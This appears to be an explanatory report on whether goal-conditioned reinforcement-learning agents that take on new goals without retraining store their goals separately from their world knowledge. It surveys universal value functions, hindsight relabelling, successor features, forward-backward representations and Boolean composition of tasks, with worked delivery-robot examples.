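# Zero-shot retasking of goal-conditioned agents as evidence for separable goals

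## What would it mean for an agent's goals to be separable?

A goal-conditioned agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that chooses its actions based on two inputs, its current situation and a description of a goal. Engineers usually train one such agent on many goals. Some of these agents can then pursue a new goal, one whose description never occurred in training, without any change to their weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Giving a trained agent a new goal in this way is called zero-shot retasking.

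A satellite-navigation unit stores its destination separately from its road map, so the driver can change the destination without changing the map. An agent that can pursue new goals without retraining may likewise store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world. It is hard to say whether this follows from the ability, partly because "separable" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

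### States, actions, rewards and policies

Many goal-conditioned agents are trained with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes this as a class of methods for sequential decision-making in which an agent interacts with an environment and tries to maximize its expected total reward.

Suppose a delivery agent works in four buildings, each with its own floor plan. Every building contains a key, a lamp, a cup and a book, and the agent must bring one of them to the front desk. Four objects and four floor plans make 16 pairs of goal and environment.

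The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next: the floor plan, where the agent and the objects are, and what the agent is carrying. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as step north or try to grip an object. The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. For example, a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was, and a grip might fail one time in ten. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, such as 1 when the right object reaches the desk and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected total reward from a state onwards under that policy, usually with later rewards counted for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a guaranteed delivery ten steps away is worth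 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and one twenty steps away is worth about 0.12.

A *world model* is information for predicting how the environment changes after each action. In the simplest case, it is the transition probabilities. Usage varies a good deal. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model.

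A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), takes a goal description g as input along with the state s. If the agent's errand changes from fetching the key to fetching the cup in the same building, only the reward changes, while the states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines the general problem this way, as a family of tasks that differ only in their reward function. Goals and world knowledge are therefore separate by construction in the problem's definition.

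The trained agent need not keep its goal separate. Training produces a function that takes a state s and a goal g and returns an action, and the definition doesn't specify what happens in between. A single value of 0.35 in some hallway, for example, reflects both that the errand is the cup and that the cup is ten steps from delivery. A network that learns such a value for every pairing of state and goal, known as a universal value function approximator, need not store those facts separately.

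Zero-shot retasking excludes only further training, so an agent that receives a new goal and searches a map for a route still qualifies. Di Ventura and colleagues use "zero-shot" more strictly. They also exclude planning at test time, because a planner puts together new behaviour, whereas a zero-shot method in their sense draws on behaviour that training has already encoded.

### Goal descriptions and the outcomes they pick out

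Goal inputs come in several forms. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys the main ones: an index into a list of objectives, target features of a state, a sentence, and a set of weights that balances several objectives. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses formulas of linear temporal logic, a formal language for goals that unfold over time, with operators such as "eventually" and "next".

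| Form of the goal input | The cup errand in that form | What ties it to an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 0, 0, 1, 0 | The order of the objects in training |
| Target state | An image of the cup on the desk | A measure of distance between the present state and the target |
| Reward weights | 1 for "cup delivered", −0.1 for "collision" | A weighted sum of those features at each step |
| Formula | Eventually (cup at desk) | A rule that decides which sequences of states satisfy it |
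| Sentence | "Bring the cup to the desk" | A judgement, often a learned one, of whether the state fits the words |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards it. Without that function, the string 0, 0, 1, 0 would have no connection to cups.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics. The syntax of a goal is its form, and its semantics is what the form refers to, which in the paper's main example is a ranking of policies from better to worse. Different forms can have the same meaning. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In another of the paper's examples, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are roughly the same goal, though the second is easier to start planning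 from. The same form can also refer to different things. "The cup" refers to a spot beside the stairs in one building and a kitchen shelf in another.

This affects what counts as a new goal. If an agent that has learned to fetch the cup is now asked for the "mug", the goal is the same but its description is new, so success is evidence about the agent's vocabulary. Even a real change of goal may not show in behaviour. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that distinct reward functions may produce indistinguishable behaviour. Similarly, when the cup and the book share a shelf, the delivery agent takes the same walk there for both.

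Goals are also harder to separate from knowledge when they are given as sentences. To act on "bring something to drink from", an agent needs to have learned what cups are for, so it uses some of its knowledge of the world to interpret the goal. Interpreting a set of coordinates takes much less knowledge. This difference between goal inputs is apparent even without looking inside a network.

### Three strengths of the claim

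An agent's goals are *separable at the input* if someone can change the goal from outside and the agent's behaviour changes to match. This definition concerns only behaviour, not internals. Any agent that follows its goal descriptions meets it for the goals on which it succeeds.

Goals are *separable in information* if someone can use the agent's choices or the activity inside its network to recover a world model that does not depend on the current goal.

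An agent can be separable at the input and still give away almost nothing about its world. Put the delivery agent in front of two hatches, and let the goal be that a named object is in its gripper straight after the next action. Suppose it always tries the hatch with the better chance and changes hatches when the goal changes from the cup to the book. It obeys as well as any agent could. From its choices an observer learns that one hatch is at least as good a bet as the other, but not whether that hatch works nine times in ten or one time in a thousand. Richens and colleagues prove the general version. For an agent that is optimal at goals which must come true right after its first action, no procedure can confine a transition probability to anything narrower than the whole range from 0 to 1. (For long chains of sub-goals the same paper proves nearly the opposite, that the policy does determine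 a world model.)

An agent's goals are *separable in mechanism* if a distinct internal variable holds the goal and the same process reads that variable whatever the goal is, so that changing the variable redirects the agent. For example, a navigation unit stores its destination separately from its map.

Recoverable information does not guarantee a mechanism of this kind. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a network in which one part of a layer contains a world model, but everything downstream uses only the other part. Their definition of a world model covers the present state of the world and not the effects of actions, but the same construction applies here. The delivery agent could have a layer whose left half holds an accurate floor plan, the same for every errand, and whose right half holds a ready-made route for each errand,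 with only the right half connected to the motors. An analyst could recover the complete floor plan from the left half, but erasing it would not change the agent's deliveries. Richens and colleagues similarly caution that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Evidence for a mechanism has to come from intervening on it. Li and colleagues describe a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which researchers found a single neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The equivalent experiment for a goal is to find the variable that represents "cup", overwrite it with "book", and see whether the agent fetches the book in all four buildings.

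That experiment tests only half of the definition. A network might contain four complete sub-networks, one for each object, and a switch that selects among them. Overwriting the switch would redirect the agent, but the sub-networks would share no machinery, and the switch would have no sub-network to select for a fifth object. The definition excludes this case by requiring a shared process.

### Two delivery agents with the same score

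Two versions of the delivery agent could both succeed on all 16 pairs of building and object. One, the route-storer, keeps a list of 16 routes, looks up the one for the given building and object, and replays it. The other, the planner, keeps a map of each building with the objects marked on it, sets the requested object as its target, and searches the map for a path.

The planner and the route-storer both meet the formal definition of a goal-conditioned agent. Colas and colleagues note that a collection of separate policies fits the definition as long as a rule retrieves the right policy for each goal, and the route-storer is such a collection. Both agents are also separable at the input, since changing "key" to "lamp" changes where each of them goes, but only the planner is separable in mechanism.

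Information is less clear-cut. A reader can learn from the 16 routes that certain corridors are open and, if the routes are the shortest possible, that certain shortcuts don't exist. But the routes leave out most of each building, while the planner's map shows the whole floor for every errand.

We can't tell these agents apart by their scores on the 16 pairs, but we can by changing the building. Suppose we lock a door on the usual route to the cup and mark the lock on the planner's map. The planner takes another route if there is one, while the route-storer walks into the door. Psychologists use a similar test on animals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. The experimenter moves the water, and if the rat soon stops running to the old spot, researchers take this as evidence that it has a goal rather than just a habit. Such a test changes the facts but keeps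 the goal, and zero-shot retasking does the reverse. The case for separability is strongest when an agent passes both.

### The inference from new goals

This report examines the inference that if an agent pursues goals it wasn't trained on, it holds its goal separately from its knowledge of the world. The premise describes behaviour and establishes, at most, that the goal is separable at the input for the goals tested. People who draw the conclusion generally mean that the goal is separable in information or mechanism.

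Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, care about the inference from retasking to separable goals because safety depends on both an agent's goals and its beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and that a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination will set the pizza down in traffic. If an agent's goals and beliefs are mechanistically separate, engineers might be able to correct a bad goal while keeping everything else the agent has learned. If they are not, a new goal description may change the agent's behaviour only in the cases that engineers check.

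The inference has some force, because success on a pair left out of training counts against pure storage. Suppose both delivery agents are trained on 15 of the 16 pairs, leaving out the lamp in the third building. The route-storer fails on that pair because it has no entry for it, while the planner succeeds because its map of the third building shows the lamp.

Success on a held-out goal does not show that the agent is a planner, though. A third design could store one route to each room of each building, plus a list of which object is in which room. If its other errands in the third building took it to the lamp's room, it fetches the lamp at the first request. It has a kind of goal variable, the room number, and it uses the same routes for different objects, but it cannot plan, so it fails when a door on its route is locked. Designs like this suggest that separability in mechanism comes in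 degrees, and that an agent with quite a low degree of it can still succeed on a held-out goal.

Failure is also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that fails consistently may have the goal but lack the ability. A planner that reaches the lamp but drops it scores as badly as the route-storer.

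Both problems reflect a more general one that Levine raises about behaviour, which is that the same actions are consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. An agent heading to the kitchen may have the cup as its target and a correct map, or the lamp as its target and a map that wrongly places the lamp in the kitchen. The experimenter's input of "cup" establishes which goal the agent received, but concluding that the agent is pursuing that goal requires a further assumption.

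*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on prior assumptions about what goals and agents are, and probes of a network depend on an interpretation of its internal states. That may be right about goal-directedness, but separability is a narrower question and does not obviously have the same problem. An experiment can settle whether the agent fetches the book after someone overwrites one internal variable, regardless of what that variable should be called.

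## How can a trained agent pursue a goal it was never trained on?

An agent whose weights no longer change must pursue a new goal using what it stored during training. The planner in the delivery example stored a map. Most methods for zero-shot retasking instead store predictions of what will happen if the agent behaves in a particular way. These predictions combine facts about the building with facts about the agent's own habits. The methods differ in how they combine the two and in where the goal enters the computation.

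### One value function for all goals

A value function usually covers one goal. An agent could learn a separate one for each of a hundred goals, but it would still have none for the next goal. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network to estimate V(s, g), the expected return from state s for an agent that pursues goal g as well as possible. To choose what to do, the agent uses a version that also takes an action as input, Q(s, a, g), and picks the available action with the highest value.

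Because the goal is an ordinary input, the network returns a number for any goal, including one it has never received. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) points out that the quality of that number depends on interpolation. The network has to fill in values between the goals it was trained on, much as a curve drawn through measured points supplies values between them.

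Schaul and colleagues compared two designs. The simpler one joins the state and the goal into one input and passes it through a single network. The two-stream design uses one sub-network to turn the state into a short vector, called an embedding, and another to turn the goal into an embedding of the same length. The goal is processed separately from the state until the last step, when a simple operation such as a dot product combines the two embeddings into a value.

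That design also allows faster training. The known values form a table with one row per state and one column per goal. For a building with 100 locations, any of which can be the target, the table has 10,000 entries. Neighbouring targets have nearly identical columns, so the table is repetitive. Factorizing it gives each row and column a short list of numbers, chosen so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list approximates the entry where they cross. With seven numbers per list, 1,400 numbers approximate all 10,000 entries. The state network then learns to produce the row lists, and the goal network learns to produce the column lists. Schaul and colleagues found this about ten times faster than training the whole network on the values directly. Even if a state and a goal never occurred together in training, the dot product of their lists gives a value for the pair.

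The short lists capture some of the building's layout. In a maze of four rooms, a factorization used three numbers per list. One seemed to distinguish corners from the inside of rooms, and the other two together seemed to encode which room a place was in. The network learns these features because places that share them have similar values, but it doesn't record that a particular doorway is open.

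When Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the goals in a one-room grid, it reached a useful level on the other half. In a harder test, they trained only on goals in three of four rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The agent scored 24%, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%. It was helped by training data that included states in the fourth room as starting points for goals elsewhere. Because the network's state and goal streams shared features, the goal stream could use what the state stream had learned about those places. The researchers also supplied exact values for training. When a network learned from rewards instead, training was prone to instability, and the network generalized well only once it had trained on about a quarter of all state-goal pairs.

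An analyst may be able to work the transition probabilities back out of accurate values, but an agent with a universal value function approximator (UVFA) has no entry for a door that it could change when the door closes. (A relative, the extended value function, also handles goals joined by "and", "or" and "not".)

### Learning from failed attempts

A universal value function needs experience of reaching many goals, but an untrained agent rarely reaches any. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a target pattern, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches the target. Forty bits have about a trillion possible patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random practically never reaches the target. Its attempts all receive the same string of −1s, which gives it nothing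 to learn from.

The remedy is to relabel the attempt with the goal the agent actually reached. If the delivery agent sets off for the cup and ends up beside the lamp, the method records the lamp as the goal of that attempt.

1. Store every step of the walk with the original goal, "cup", and the rewards the agent received.
2. Find a goal that the final state does satisfy, here "lamp".
3. Work out what the rewards would have been if "lamp" had been the goal all along, and store every step again with that goal and those rewards.
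4. Train on both copies.

The second copy records a successful trip to the lamp. The agent was not heading for the lamp when it walked there, so training on this copy requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one way of behaving from data produced by another. The designer also has to supply a rule for finding a goal that a given state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are target positions, but when they are sentences it requires judging which descriptions fit the state.

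Relabelling is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but does not affect the environment's dynamics, as Andrychowicz and colleagues note. Since the problem's definition separates goals from transitions, relabelling can provide more training data without collecting new experience.

In the bit-flipping task, a standard value-learning algorithm solved problems of at most 13 bits, or 8,192 patterns. With relabelling, it solved problems of up to 50 bits, or about a quadrillion patterns. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of those, so nearly every goal was new to the agent. The retasking was easier than the number of goals implies, because a short rule solves the task: flip any bit that differs from the target. Each action also has the same effect in every state, so the agent has less to learn than it would in a building with walls. The same method also trained a simulated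 robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to target positions, and the policies worked on a physical arm.

During training, the stored steps record how the environment behaves, and this record is the same for all goals. The trained agent doesn't need the record to act. It uses a policy or value function that takes the goal as an input, as a UVFA does.

### Describing a goal by how far away it is

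*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) changes the goal input. It describes a goal by its temporal distance from every other state, which in a deterministic environment is the number of steps on the shortest path. The cup might be 4 steps from the stairs, 10 from the hallway and 23 from the front desk. These distances carry the same information as optimal values, because with a reward of 1 on arrival, the optimal value is the discount factor raised to the power of the distance.

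Park and colleagues prove that this list of distances contains enough information for an optimal policy. They also prove that two images of the same state, such as images taken in different light, have the same list, provided that no image could have come from two different states. The full list is too long to use in practice, so they train a two-stream value function and give the output of its goal stream, a short stand-in for the list, to a separate policy as its goal input. This consistently improved how well agents reached their goals across 20 simulated robot movement and manipulation tasks, some with camera images as input.

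The improvement came from putting knowledge of the environment into the goal input. Closing a door changes the cup's distances from many locations but not its coordinates, so an agent whose goal is described by those distances would need a new description of the same goal. The agent got better at reaching goals as its goals became less separate from its world knowledge, which makes it harder to treat skill at reaching goals as a sign of that separation.

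### Storing what will happen and weighting it later

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the goal out of the stored predictions altogether. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features of that step, r = φ · w. The features φ might be "picked up the key" and "picked up the lamp", and the weights w express how much each one is worth. The total reward is then a sum of weighted sums, and the weights, which are the same at every step, come out in front:

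Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The vector ψ(s, a) holds the *successor features*. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a particular policy.

Put the delivery agent at a junction with a corridor on each side. Its stored policy is to walk to the end of the chosen corridor, go through the door straight ahead and take the first object it finds. The errand ends there. If we leave out discounting, the entries of ψ are simply the probabilities of coming away with the key and with the lamp:

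- ψ(left) = (0.9, 0.1)
- ψ(right) = (0.2, 0.8)

A request for the key sets w = (1, 0), which makes going left worth 0.9 and going right 0.2, so the agent goes left. A request for the lamp sets w = (0, 1), which makes left worth 0.1 and right 0.8, so the agent goes right. It changes its choice without learning or search. It can also handle a mixture of goals, such as w = (1, 2), where the lamp is worth twice as much as the key. Left is then worth 1.1 and right 1.8, so the agent goes right.

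The predictions describe what happens under the stored policy, so they can miss better ways to reach a goal. Suppose a side door in the left corridor leads to a cupboard that always holds a lamp. The stored policy never uses the side door, so the lamp entry for going left stays at 0.1. When asked for the lamp, the agent goes right, with a success rate of 0.8, even though going left and using the side door would raise it to 1.

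Barreto and colleagues deal with this by storing successor features for several policies, one for each goal the agent has learned. Given new weights, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They call this *generalized policy improvement*. If a second stored policy does use the side door, its entry for going left is (0, 1), so the agent now goes left when asked for the lamp. The agent repeats the comparison at every step, so it can switch policies partway and do better than it would by following either one throughout.

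They prove that the combined policy does at least as well as every stored one, apart from an allowance for errors in the stored values. Another theorem limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new goal. Ignoring these errors, the limit is the distance between the new weights and the nearest learned weights, multiplied by the largest feature size and by 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and the largest feature size is 1, the limit is 20 times this distance. The weights for "key" and "lamp" are about 1.41 apart, so the theorem allows a shortfall of about 28 in a task where a delivery is worth at most 1. The guarantee is useful only for goals very close to old ones. The flip in the example works because the stored policy happens to behave sensibly for both objects.

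Agents with successor features performed better in experiments than the guarantee required. In a four-room world with three classes of objects, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over a sequence of 250 tasks, they earned more than twice the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies. The agents kept learning throughout, so this is evidence of fast transfer more than of zero-shot retasking. An experiment with a simulated two-joint arm came closer to zero-shot retasking. Barreto and colleagues defined 12 target positions and trained the arm on 4 of them, and its performance on the other 8 also improved.

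In the arm experiment, "never trained on" means only that the arm never practised reaching the 8 held-out targets. The features were the (negative) distances to all 12 targets, so while the arm practised reaching the other 4, its network was also learning to predict how far it would be from the held-out ones. At test time, the new weights selected predictions the network had already learned. The agent would have had no feature for a thirteenth target, and could only have approximated it with some weighting of the existing twelve.

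### Preparing for any reward

Choosing features in advance requires some idea of future goals. Behavioural foundation models are designed to avoid this requirement. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) describe them as agents that train on recorded behaviour without rewards, then approximate the optimal policy for whatever reward function someone specifies later. A prominent kind uses the *forward-backward representation*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021.

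It starts from the successor measure, the expected discounted time an agent will spend in each part of the state space if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Two networks approximate this measure. The forward network F takes the current state s, the action a and a vector z, and the backward network B takes a possible future state s′. The dot product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how much the agent will visit s′, relative to how often s′ occurs in the recorded data.

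The vector z labels a policy, so that F can make predictions for that policy. It also represents the goal, because the policy labelled z picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Training draws many vectors z at random and fits F and B to the recorded data for each. Given a reward function, the agent computes z by multiplying each recorded state's B vector by that state's reward and averaging the results. If only one state has a reward, z points in the direction of that state's B vector. The agent then follows the policy labelled z.

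A continuous family of policies replaces the handful stored with successor features, and the new goal determines which one the agent follows. In the ideal case, where the networks are exact and the goal's vector z falls within the range covered in training, that policy is optimal. As with successor features, a vector of fixed length can express only some reward functions.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tests a simpler way to get the state features. A network learns to predict the features of the next state. With this objective alone, the features collapse and lose the distinctions that later tasks need. Adding a term that pushes the features to stay distinct produces agents that compete with those trained by more complicated methods. To take on a new reward, the agent finds the z for which φ(s) · z best matches that reward.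 The predictor's role is to shape the features. Although it is close to being a world model, the agent does not use it to search for a route as the planner does, because the paper uses "zero-shot" in the strict sense that excludes planning.

Forward-backward agents are designed so that the goal is mechanically separable. F takes the goal variable z as input for every goal, so overwriting z redirects the agent. But each of F's predictions is about what will follow under the policy for one particular goal. B is the same for all goals, but it only encodes states and predicts nothing without F. An agent can therefore have a separate goal variable even when all its predictions about the world depend on the goal.

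### When the world changes and the goal does not

This dependence makes no difference while the building stays as it was. It matters when a door closes.

| Method | Where the goal enters | What the trained agent stores | What a closed door makes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UVFA, with or without hindsight relabelling | As an input to the value network | A return for each pairing of state and goal | Every value that relied on the door |
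| Dual goal representation | As an input that encodes distances | A goal encoder and a policy | The encoded goal and the policy |
| Successor features | As weights on stored predictions | Feature totals for each stored policy | The totals of every policy that used the door |
| Forward-backward representation | As a vector z that selects a policy and scores its actions | Future visits under each policy | The visits for every z whose policy used the door |
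| Planner with a map | As the target of a search | Which moves lead where | One entry in the map |

If the left corridor at the junction is blocked, going left yields nothing, so the true ψ(left) becomes (0, 0), but the agent's stored ψ(left) is still (0.9, 0.1). When the agent is asked for the key, it compares 0.9 with 0.2 and walks left into the barrier, although going right would find the key one time in five. When it is asked for the lamp, it compares 0.1 with 0.8 and correctly goes right. An experimenter who checked only that the agent could switch from key to lamp would miss the error.

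Such an agent can adjust to a new reward more easily than to a new barrier because of how it calculates values. In the simplest case, each feature marks one state. *Reward Bases* writes the values of all states as V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …, where r lists the reward in each state and T holds the transition probabilities under the current policy. Collecting the terms gives V = Mr, with M = I + γT + γ²T² + …. An agent that has stored M can calculate the values for a new r with one multiplication. But M includes every power of T, one for each number of steps ahead, so changing a single corridor can alter entries throughout M. The agent has to relearn those entries from experience, usually starting with the states next to the barrier and working back towards the junction.

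Barreto and colleagues list as an advantage of successor features that when either the rewards or the dynamics change, only the relevant module needs relearning. That is a fair comparison with a single value function, which combines the two. But the dynamics module, as they acknowledge, describes what happens under one policy, not the whole environment. The planner, by contrast, corrects one entry in its model and recomputes its routes for every goal.

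Psychologists use two tests for this difference. *Reward revaluation* changes what outcomes are worth, and *transition revaluation* changes which outcomes follow. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used both in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* to find out what people store. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task in a simple form. Participants learn two chains of three pictures, each chain ending in a reward, say ten coins for chain A and one for chain B. They then see each chain again from the second picture onward, with a change. In the reward condition, the two rewards swap places. In the transition condition, the two final pictures swap places, and each keeps its old reward. Participants then choose between the two opening pictures, and in both conditions the right choice is now the one that starts chain B.

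A learner that stores only a total value for each opening picture fails both tests, because it never revisits the opening pictures after the change. A learner with a full model passes both by working through the chain again. A learner that stores successor predictions passes the reward test because it can apply the new reward to the final picture it predicts. It fails the transition test because it still predicts that the first picture of chain A leads to the old final picture. In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which fits the idea that people partly rely on stored successor predictions.

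A lag after a change in transitions has another possible explanation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of a learner that has a full model but updates its rewards quickly (learning rate 0.9) and its transitions slowly (0.3). A person who learned this way would also lag, while storing goals and world knowledge separately, so the lag alone does not establish what people store. The inference is more secure for artificial agents because the designer knows what the agent stores.

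Bobrin and colleagues tested forward-backward agents in worlds whose dynamics vary. In one set of experiments, the agents trained on random walks through 30 four-room layouts with different door and wall positions, then had to reach targets in 20 new layouts. They could not see the whole layout and were not told which one they were in. The forward-backward agent scored 0.25 on the training layouts and 0.15 on the new ones, no better than an agent that moved at random. The researchers attribute the failure to averaging. If the nearest open door is on the left in some layouts and on the right in others, F learns a blend of the two futures, and the resulting policy suits neither. This test differs from closing a door in a single familiar building, and part of the difficulty is that the agent lacked information about where it was. But when Bobrin and colleagues gave the agent a label for each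 training layout, it scored 0.90 on those layouts and only 0.10 on new ones. It could pursue new targets in layouts it knew, but what it had learned about their walls did not help it in unfamiliar ones.

An agent can switch goals instantly using predictions about particular policies, even if it has no world model that it could update separately. Retasking in a fixed environment is therefore weak evidence that such a model exists.

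Bobrin and colleagues propose a fix that partly separates the goal from the environment. An extra network takes a short, reward-free record of random exploration in the new building and summarizes the layout as a vector h. The forward network then receives h and z as separate inputs, one for the building and one for the goal, and either can change without retraining. This raised the score on new layouts from 0.15 to 0.40. A variant that draws the goal vectors z from a region around h during training scored 0.61. Each layout then has its own part of the goal space, so conflicting layouts interfere less. As with dual goal representations, the better score came from tying the goal more closely to the environment.

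## Can goals be combined with and, or and not without more training?

A delivery agent can fetch a key, a lamp, a cup and a book. If people could combine these orders, it could also take new ones, such as "the cup or the book" and "anything but the key". Four objects form 15 non-empty sets, and 40 form about a trillion, far too many to practise one by one.

In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) give a rule for combining goals an agent has already practised. They treat each task as a set of acceptable outcomes, so "or", "and" and "not" become operations on sets. They prove that applying the matching operations to the agent's learned values produces optimal behaviour for the combined task, with no further training.

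### A value for every outcome

Ordinary value functions do not hold enough information to combine goals with and, or and not. Suppose an agent has learned two tasks: bring the cup or the book, and bring the book or the key. Only the book satisfies both. From the agent's current position, delivering the key takes 3 steps, the cup 4 and the book 10. Its value for "cup or book" reflects the shorter trip, for the cup, and its value for "book or key" reflects the trip for the key. Neither value depends on where the book is, so no calculation on the two could lead the agent to it.

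Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore give each task an *extended value function*, Q(s, g, a), which estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and then heads for outcome g. The function covers every outcome, including those that don't satisfy the task, so the function for "cup or book" also has an entry for delivering the lamp. The agent takes the action with the highest value for any outcome.

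A penalty keeps the entries distinct. If the agent ends its errand at an outcome other than g, the entry for g receives a reward so low that taking fewer steps cannot make up for it. Without the penalty, the agent would score best on the book entry by delivering the nearby cup, which the task also rewards, so the book entry would describe the same trip as the cup entry.

The proofs require all tasks to share the same states, actions and transitions, and the same set of final states, where a task can end. Transitions must be deterministic, so each action in a given state has one certain result. Tasks can differ only in their rewards for final states, so a step down a corridor earns the same reward in every task. For the operations to obey all the laws of logic, final states must also have only two possible rewards, one for wanted outcomes and one for unwanted ones.

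### The three rules on four objects

Let each step cost 0.1, a wanted object earn 2 and an unwanted one earn 0, with no discounting. Two special tasks serve as reference points. The *universal* task wants every object, and the *empty* task wants none. The rules apply separately to each outcome:

- **Or:** take the larger of the two tasks' values.
- **And:** take the smaller.
- **Not:** add the universal and empty values, then subtract the task's own value.

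For the best first action towards each object, the values are:

| Task | Cup | Book | Key | Lamp | Agent brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | Key |
| Empty | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | Key |
| {cup, book} | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | Cup |
| {book, key} | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.6 | Key |
| {cup, book} or {book, key} | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.6 | Key |
| {cup, book} and {book, key} | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | Book |
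| Not {cup, book} | −0.4 | −1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | Key |

Under "or", three objects have positive values, and the agent brings the nearest. Under "and", only the book has a positive value, so the agent brings it even though the cup and key are nearer. When "not" is applied to {cup, book}, the goal objects are the key and the lamp.

"Optimal" here means earning the most reward, which may not be what the person wanted. If the book were 24 steps away, its value under "and" would be −0.4, and the agent would do better by ending the errand with the unwanted key, which has a value of −0.3. A designer can prevent this by making the reward for a wanted object large enough.

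The two learned tasks are enough to express every set of these four objects, because no two objects belong to the same tasks. The book belongs to both tasks, the cup only to the first, the key only to the second, and the lamp to neither. In general, K well-chosen base tasks are enough to distinguish 2^K outcomes, which form 2^(2^K) sets. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms. Their agent learned one task of reaching either top room and another of reaching either left room. Combining the values it learned for these two tasks gave the values for all 16 possible tasks, including "neither top nor left", which meant reaching the bottom-right room that neither base task had rewarded. With 40 goals, the method needed at most 7 base tasks, while an earlier method that handled only "or" needed 40.

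They also tried the rules on a game that the agent saw as raw images, with squares and circles in three colours. A network learned two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. By combining the network's values for these tasks, the agent could then collect blue squares, anything blue or square, and anything blue or square but not both.

Earlier methods could handle "and" only approximately. Many used *soft* value functions, which include a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. According to Nangue Tasse and colleagues, these functions allowed an exact "or", but for "and" Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues averaged the two tasks' values in 2018, with results close to optimal. Averaging gives partial credit to an object that satisfies only one of the tasks. In the delivery example, without the bonus, the book would still earn 2, but the cup and the key would each earn 1. If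 the book were 14 steps away, its value would be 0.6, below the key's 0.7, so the agent would bring the key. Under the minimum rule, it would still bring the book.

### Two learned functions are enough

Each object's column in the table contains only two different numbers. The cup is worth 1.6 or −0.4 in every task, and the book 1.0 or −1.0. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) that this always happens under the assumptions above. They credit Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2022) with first noticing it.

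The proof depends on the penalty, which makes the entry for the cup describe a trip to the cup. The best trip is therefore the same for every task, and so are the rewards along the way. Only the final reward depends on the task, and it has two possible values. A task's values for one outcome, across all states and actions, form a *slice* of its extended value function. This slice is identical to the universal task's slice if the outcome is one of the task's goals, and to the empty task's slice otherwise.

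The agent can therefore combine tasks without doing arithmetic on values. For {cup, book} and {book, key}, it intersects the two sets to get {book}, then copies the book slice from the universal function and the other three slices from the empty function. Two learned functions are enough for any number of goals, so the logarithmic set of base tasks is redundant. Any two tasks will work if each outcome is wanted in exactly one of them, so the agent could learn functions for {cup, book} and {key, lamp} instead of the universal and empty functions.

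The experimental results are consistent with the proof. In grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, both methods reached optimal returns given enough training, but the two-function method reached them sooner. In the game with coloured shapes, the two methods ended with similar returns. The base-task method needed fewer training steps per function but more in total, because it had more functions to train.

The combined values also contain little information. In the table, each object's universal and empty values differ by exactly 2, the difference between the two final rewards. Apart from that constant, training has supplied only the best trip to each object and the reward lost along the way.

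### When an action can have several results

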